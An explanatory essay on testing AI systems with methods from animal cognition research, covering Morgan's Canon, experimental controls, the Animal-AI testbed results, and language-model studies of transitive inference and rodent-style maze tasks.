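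"The agent only learned an association" is a rival theory about how the agent works, and it needs its own evidence. In the invented example, an experimenter who fails to show that the agent tracks food would still need evidence to conclude that it goes to the nearest wall.

Some researchers favour explanations based on associative learning because it is so common among animals. Halina's encyclopedia entry explains that this can become circular. If researchers credit association whenever the evidence fits both explanations equally well, association will look more common than it is. Researchers often have a better basis for judging machines, because someone knows how the system learned. If nearly all the food in training was behind blue walls, that is a good reason to consider seriously whether the system is following colour, whether or not that is the simpler explanation.

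Morgan's Canon, a related rule from the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, forbids explaining behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough to explain it. Buckner writes in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* that the lower processes usually include reflexes, instincts and simple associative learning.

Philosophers have objected that it is often unclear what makes one faculty higher than another. Simplicity can also favour either the higher or the lower faculty. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call argue that an understanding of other minds explains many experiments with chimpanzees at once, while the supposedly simpler account needs a new rule of behaviour for each experiment. The philosopher Elliott Sober adds that simplicity makes an explanation more plausible only under certain background assumptions, which vary from case to case.

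Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich defend a different reading of Morgan. They say he rejected simplicity as a guide and thought that higher faculties were rarer because they evolve from lower ones. That is a sensible reason for caution about animals, but it doesn't apply to machines, whose abilities didn't evolve.

Ullman nevertheless recommends starting from a strong presumption that a language model has no theory of mind, because people see minds too readily. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, almost everyone who watched a film of moving shapes described them in human terms, as chasing or fighting one another. This is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something non-human, usually without sufficient evidence. Anthropocentrism, which treats humans as special or as the standard, leads to the opposite error of missing abilities that other systems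 have.

People tend to see minds everywhere, which is a good reason to distrust a first impression. This tendency matters much less once an experiment has controls, because a control works whatever the experimenter expected. A stronger reason to doubt a language model's success is that the test may have been in its training data.

How much evidence to demand also depends on the consequences of being wrong. If a company wrongly believes its car keeps track of a child who has stepped behind a van, it may cause a death, whereas if it wrongly doubts this, it may only lose time on further testing.

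### Loaded words

*Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care* (Shevlin and Halina, 2019) makes a related point about words such as "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind". Psychologists have long argued over what evidence would justify using these words even for animals, so AI researchers who use them casually risk causing confusion. Some psychological terms also have moral implications. A reader told that a program has "intrinsic motivation" may suppose that it has desires, or even responsibilities. Familiar terms can also obscure new abilities. If a machine classifies images in a way no animal does, inventing a term for this may be more useful than calling it perception.

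Shevlin and Halina's main case is Machine Theory of Mind, a 2018 project in which Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict how simulated agents would move around a grid. ToMnet went on to pass a test of false belief. Shevlin and Halina praise the project for engaging closely with psychology, but they say psychologists would describe ToMnet as reading behaviour, which means predicting what others will do without attributing beliefs to them. For example, it could apply a rule that agents go to wherever they last saw the reward. Psychologists had long suspected that an animal could pass the tests this way, but they never knew an animal's full learning history. Shevlin and Halina say ToMnet proves that it is possible to pass by reading behaviour alone.

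That conclusion is premature. ToMnet learned only from watching behaviour, but that doesn't settle what it learned, since children can't observe beliefs directly either. The network might have come to represent what each agent had seen, which would be at least part of a theory of mind. To rule this out, researchers would need to examine the network or give it harder tests. In one kind of test designed for chimpanzees, an animal finds out for itself what it can see through, then must predict what a rival will see. Rules learned from watching others shouldn't help, because the animal has never watched anyone in that situation.

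### Whether controls can settle the matter

Even if an agent passes every test in the table, a sceptic can nearly always propose that it learned some more complicated association that happens to fit. The philosopher Tobias Starzak and the psychologist Russell Gray note that researchers can construct such an account after the fact for any result. This is a case of underdetermination, in which the evidence fits two or more hypotheses and doesn't show which is correct.

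People who believe an animal has an ability can also explain away evidence against it. When chimpanzees failed some tests of whether they understood what others could see, researchers blamed unnatural or badly designed experiments and built better ones. They had good grounds for this, as the dog experiments show, but if researchers blame the test for every failure, no result can count as evidence that the animal lacks the ability.

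Controls can still rule out particular explanations. If an agent reliably goes to the farther of two grey walls, a nearest-wall rule can't fully explain its behaviour. Some other association might, but that idea predicts nothing until someone specifies the association. The fair response is to ask both sides to state their predictions before the next experiment. If one side has to add a new rule after every result while the other keeps predicting correctly, the evidence favours the side that predicts correctly, though it never reaches certainty.

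AI researchers can also control what an agent learns from, which is usually impossible with a crow. If they suspect that the agent relies on a colour cue, they can train a new copy in a world without blue walls and see whether it still finds the food. This is harder with commercial language models, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data.

Many processes can produce the same success. As a partial remedy, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues proposed in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (2022) that researchers judge a hypothesis by the whole pattern of errors, limits and biases. Fewer plausible explanations fit that pattern than fit success alone.

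In the workshop experiment that GPT-5 passed, for example, an older model, GPT-4o, was sometimes entirely right about where a character would look for an object and sometimes entirely wrong. In many of the wrong answers it chose whichever container now stood where the correct one had been, as if the character remembered the place but forgot which container was there. A bare score would have hidden this pattern, which suggests what the model was doing and what to test next.

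Signatures have limits when applied to machines. People and animals forget, so errors that increase with delay suggest they are relying on memory. A program might store the position of hidden food perfectly and never show that pattern. A language model might reproduce typical human mistakes because it learned from human writing. A matching pattern is therefore good evidence only if researchers can rule out imitation, and a missing pattern doesn't prove that the ability is absent.

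Part of the dispute also comes from wrongly treating associative learning and more complex cognition as mutually exclusive. Halina points out in an encyclopedia entry that both may contribute to the same behaviour. For example, an agent could learn through reward to keep track of hidden objects, in which case association would explain how it acquired object permanence. Starzak and Gray suggest replacing the yes-or-no question with more specific ones, such as what information an animal can pick up and how flexibly it can use it.

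Those questions are usually enough for deciding where to use an AI system. If an associative explanation and one based on object permanence predict the same behaviour in every situation the system will meet, the choice between them has no practical consequences. If their predictions differ in one of those situations, the next control should test it.

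## What the tests have shown, and their limits

The first large set of results came from the 2019 competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, which more than 60 teams entered. The best agents passed about 40% of the tasks, while Crosby passed all of them when he played the game.

For comparison, Crosby also wrote a simple agent by hand that only steered towards green and yellow and away from red. It passed 34% of the tests, so about a third of the testbed requires no memory, planning or grasp of how objects behave. An entrant that scored 35% might have had some of these abilities or none of them.

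The totals also hid a difference between the reactive agent and the best entrants. The reactive agent scored zero on detour tasks, where an obstacle stands between the agent and the food, and on tasks where the agent must locate food by elimination. The best scores by any entrant were 33% on detours and 26% on elimination, so some entrants had learned something the reactive agent lacked. These scores were still far below the 90% that Crosby suggested as a sign of a robust solution.

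In one task, food sits in a transparent tube with its open ends to the sides, so the agent has to move away from the food to reach it. The best agent passed seven of the nine variations. It bumped into the tube and then immediately tried another route. Other agents kept bumping into it until time ran out, as some animals do. Trying another route after a collision is useful, but an agent that understood transparent walls should have gone round the tube without hitting it first.

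### Children on the same tasks

For *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues turned 40 of the tasks, four from each level, into an online game for children aged 6 to 10. Fifty-nine children finished it. The researchers excluded seven who had done badly on the basic food-finding tasks, because the game might have crashed, and applied the same rule to the competition entries. That left 52 children and 30 agents.

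On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. The two groups did about equally well on the first two levels, which test finding food and choosing between foods, but the children did better on the other eight. At least six children passed each task, which confirmed the designers' untested assumption that people could do the tasks with this arena and these controls.

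The conditions were not equal for the children and the agents. The children watched a two-minute video, could practise as much as they liked and had twice as long for each task, because they were playing through a web browser and needed time to react. The agents' makers could train them in the arena for months. Age made no clear difference to the children's scores, but experience with joystick-controlled games seemed to help, so the game partly tested skill at video games.

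Some errors suggest that the agents relied on shortcuts. They did much worse on a simple food-finding task when the walls, floor and ceiling had unfamiliar colours. Voudouris and colleagues draw the same conclusion from two tasks with a Y-shaped fence, which they say differed only in where the agent and the food were. That example is weaker because one of the tasks may simply be a harder detour. In that task the agent started inside the fence and had to turn away from the food to get out, whereas in the other it started outside.

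The two best agents, ironbar and the competition winner Trrrrr, each earned about 49% of the points and outscored roughly a fifth of the children, but their results on individual levels and tasks differed. On the first level, ironbar beat 97% of the children and Trrrrr beat 46%. On the level with changed colours, ironbar beat only 1% and Trrrrr 18%. Trrrrr tended to seek out ramps but failed two ramp tasks that ironbar passed.

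### What later agents added

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues later tried two standard reinforcement learning methods on the full testbed. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts an agent's policy in small steps. Dreamer-v3 also learns a model of its world and had done well in the video game Minecraft. In the 2019 competition, Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th out of 64 and PPO 61st, one place below an agent that moved at random.

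A hand-coded agent would have come 27th, but it had a large advantage. It used 45 simulated rays to detect which objects lay ahead and how far away they were, so it didn't have to interpret pictures.

The training was unequal too. PPO and Dreamer-v3 trained for 25 million steps and practised on one variant of every test task. Trrrrr trained for 70 million steps and ironbar for 20 million, and neither had seen the tests. Trrrrr and ironbar were both customised versions of PPO, so the same basic method finished first, second and 61st. The ranking reflects each developer's whole training effort, including the practice tasks they designed, so it is poor evidence about which learning method is better.

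Three levels were hard for everyone, including the children: object permanence and working memory, numerosity, and causal reasoning. Six-year-olds know that a ball still exists when it rolls behind a wall, so if they do badly on a level meant to test this, an agent's low score there doesn't by itself show that the agent lacks object permanence.

### How far associative learning can go

In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), Lind pointed out the paradox that researchers who study animal minds often play down associative learning as an explanation of flexible behaviour, while AI researchers have built associative learning models that beat people at chess. In 2021, Lind and Vinken used a variation of the Animal-AI Testbed to ask whether associative learning could be the general process behind intelligent behaviour in animals.

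The arena suits this question because the experimenter knows how an agent learns. If an agent that learns only by association passes a task, an animal's success on the same task isn't enough to show that it reasoned. The animal may still have reasoned, and the amount of practice it needed could help to decide, since an agent may need millions of steps to learn what a crow learns in a few trials.

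A failure is less informative. The plain version of PPO did no better than chance on most levels, but customised versions won the competition, so the plain version's failures did not show the limit of trial-and-error learning. It is also debatable whether an agent with a model of its world, such as Dreamer-v3, learns only by association.

### Estimating the abilities behind a score

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, try to work out from an agent's passes and failures which abilities it has. They describe each task by its demands, such as how far away the food is (D) and how small it is (S), and give each agent a navigation ability (N) and a visual ability (V) on the same scales. Leaving out adjustments for food that starts behind the agent or to one side, the probability of passing is:

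P(pass) = (1 − n) × σ(N − D) × σ(V − S) + n × c

Here n is the agent's noise level, between 0 and 1, c is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The function σ turns the gap between an ability and a demand into a number between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 when the two are equal and about 0.88 when the ability is two units higher. Because the formula multiplies the two results, good eyesight can't make up for bad steering. The method starts by treating every level of each ability as equally likely, then uses Bayes' theorem to find the levels that best fit the agent's record. If an agent misses distant food of every size, for example, its estimated navigation ability falls.

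Burden and colleagues applied this method to 68 competition entrants on 69 easy tasks. Two agents that passed 54% and 52% of the tasks had the same estimated visual ability, but their navigation estimates were 2.5 and 3.5 on a scale that runs to 5.3. Each navigation estimate had a standard deviation of more than one unit, so the difference may not be real. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the method predicted results on unseen tasks better than their average scores did.

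The researchers then split into two teams for a harder trial. One team invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on object permanence tasks. The other team, given only the results, described about 75% of the agents correctly. It was especially good at spotting agents that had object permanence but failed for some other reason, such as poor navigation.

The method did not detect the "fraudsters", agents that used tricks such as going to wherever they had last seen the food. This is a serious weakness, because that trick is one of the main rival explanations in research on object permanence. The method also misjudged an agent that could find hidden food only in tasks with cups. Those were the only object permanence tasks without platforms, so the model's results indicated that the agent had trouble with platforms. The statistics can separate explanations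 only if the researchers have included them in the model and the tasks can tell them apart. The method therefore still needs the control conditions that animal researchers use.

### Language models in the arena

Mecattaf and colleagues gave the 40 tasks from the children's study to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three leading models of mid-2024. Each model tried every task three times. The models passed some tasks on the first two levels and very few of the harder ones. None of them did better than the ten best entrants of 2019 on any level.

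Some of the models' difficulty came from the controls. Models received only one picture after each script, so they could turn past food without seeing it, and they often lined up almost correctly with the food and then rolled past. Models could write at most 30 short scripts per task, which penalised them when there was a lot of food to collect. They also started every task afresh, while the children could improve over all 40 tasks.

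Adding a worked example, with pictures, for the first three levels made no clear difference overall. Since the models struggled even with ordinary walls and ramps, their low scores on object permanence are very weak evidence about whether they could keep track of hidden food.

Mecattaf and colleagues accept that, in some tasks, steering may be harder than the problem the task was meant to pose. They suggest letting models act at every moment, or first training them on simple navigation. Either change would make failures on the harder tasks easier to interpret, but training the models would mean giving up one of the study's aims, which was to test them exactly as their developers supply them.

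They also criticise fixed benchmarks, but their own 40 tasks had been public for about four years. This hardly matters when the scores are low, but it would if a newer model did well. The programme has responded with a tool that automatically generates new versions of a task, with different positions, sizes and colours. This makes a memorised route useless, although a model could still have practised the same kind of task.

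### A reasoning test without an arena

Some animal experiments don't need a simulated body. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose five principles for testing language models, all taken from research on animals. Researchers should:

- design controls as if trying to prove themselves wrong
- check that success survives changes in the test materials
- study the kinds of failure
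- keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about what produces it
- give each system a fair chance to show what it can do

Test materials can affect what an animal learns. In one experiment, pigeons trained on a matching task with 24 pictures memorised the answers, but those trained with up to 768 learned the general rule.

Rane and colleagues applied the principles to transitive inference, the ability to conclude that A is bigger than C from knowing that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. They tested GPT-4o, gradually removing the clues it could take from words.

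| What GPT-4o had to compare | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Three or four items in a simple question | 100% |
| Animals listed in their true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings of letters in a stated order | 92% |
| Animals listed in the reverse of their true order | 78% |
| Unrelated words, with the order learned from feedback | 40% |

In the last test, seven words had a hidden order. The researchers showed GPT-4o two neighbouring words at a time, asked it to choose one and told it whether it was right. It learned each pair within three to five attempts. The researchers then paired words that it had never seen together, such as the second and the sixth. Each had been the right answer beside one neighbour and the wrong answer beside the other, so remembering which words were usually right would not help. GPT-4o chose correctly 40% of the time, which is roughly at chance, since guessing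 would give 50%.

Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacked a general ability to make transitive inferences. But it scored 92% on random strings, so it could make them when it knew there was an order. In the last test, it may have treated the pairs as unrelated facts to memorise. Telling the model that the words have an order, but not what the order is, would test this. If its score then rose sharply, the problem was failing to recognise the kind of task. Animals such as pigeons get no such hint, so GPT-4o's failure is still a real difference from them, although a narrower one than Rane and colleagues suggest.

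The study also found that when the order was stated, GPT-4o did better on items far apart in the list than on items close together, as people, pigeons and monkeys do.

Rane and colleagues disagree with Mecattaf and colleagues about which tests are fair. Rane's group says that problems about the physical world can obscure what a language model can do, because it has no direct experience of that world. Mecattaf's group wants physical tests because people increasingly use these models to control agents. Both positions are reasonable, since they apply to different questions. A test of whether a model can reason about order should not also require it to steer, but anyone planning to put the model in charge of a robot needs to know how well it steers.

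### Rodent tasks and newer models

Zacharie Bugaud's *CheeseBench* tested 13 newer models on nine rodent experiments, recreated as small maps made of text characters. The model can move forward, turn or stay put, and must discover what brings reward without being told the goal. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 86.7% of trials, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on 68%, and an agent acting at random on 38%. The reference figure for rodents was 78.9%.

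The clearest improvement was in the radial arm maze, where the animal must collect food from several arms and remember which ones it has visited. No open-weight model scored above 10%, but Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% with the same instructions and space for notes. The earlier failures therefore came from limits of those particular models, not of language models in general. GPT-4.1 scored zero, but it mostly stayed where it was, so its score is poor evidence about its memory.

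Newer models were not better at everything. In the shuttle box, a signal warns the animal to move to the other side before it gets a shock. The simulation replaces the shock with a loss of reward. One open-weight model succeeded 95% of the time, while most leading commercial models succeeded only 10% to 40% of the time. Bugaud suggests the commercial models were too cautious about acting early, but he hasn't tested this.

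These results don't show that Claude is better than a mouse at these tasks, because Bugaud didn't test rodents on the text maps. He estimated their scores from published experiments that used other procedures and measures, and he describes the estimates as order-of-magnitude reference points. His method also raises the models' scores, because for each task he took the best result from three ways of displaying the map. Using only one display lowers scores by about 5 to 15 percentage points, which could put Claude Opus 4.7 below the rodent figure.

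The set-up can matter as much as the model. One open-weight model's score ranged from 20% to 57% depending on factors such as how many moves it made at a time and how much of its history it could see. Each condition had only 15 trials per task, so the exact figures are uncertain. Bugaud accepts the general point and says the benchmark measures a model together with its interface.

### What changes when an animal test becomes a program

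The water maze shows how an animal experiment can stop testing the original ability when it is adapted for AI. A rodent swims around a pool until it finds a platform hidden under the surface, and over repeated trials it learns to locate the platform using landmarks. In *CheeseBench*, the platform appears as a symbol on the map. A simple program that reads the map and plots a route succeeds every time without remembering anything from earlier trials, and a language model may do the same.

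Reading a whole map at once is a useful ability, but the water maze was designed to measure a different one. Tests built for animals may misclassify an ability like this or miss it. Burden and colleagues' method has a similar limitation, because it estimates only the abilities that researchers have thought to include. A tester who wants to find abilities that no animal has will also need other tests.

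Researchers can also lose important controls when they adapt an animal test for AI. Crosby notes that an agent can solve one of the testbed's counting tasks by comparing how densely the food is packed. When Brannon and Terrace studied number in macaques, they used seven sets of pictures to rule out such shortcuts, varying the size of the items and the area they covered. An AI version of a counting test needs the same variation before a high score is evidence of counting.

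Success in a simulation may not carry over to the physical world either, and none of the studies described here put its agents into a robot. Mecattaf and colleagues defend simulation as a step towards physical tests, which are slower, more expensive and sometimes dangerous. Voudouris and colleagues have suggested building a real copy of the arena for animals, or letting them play the simulated version with a joystick. With a physical copy, researchers could also test more directly whether success carries over, by building a robot with the simulated agent's simple body and comparing the two on the same tasks.
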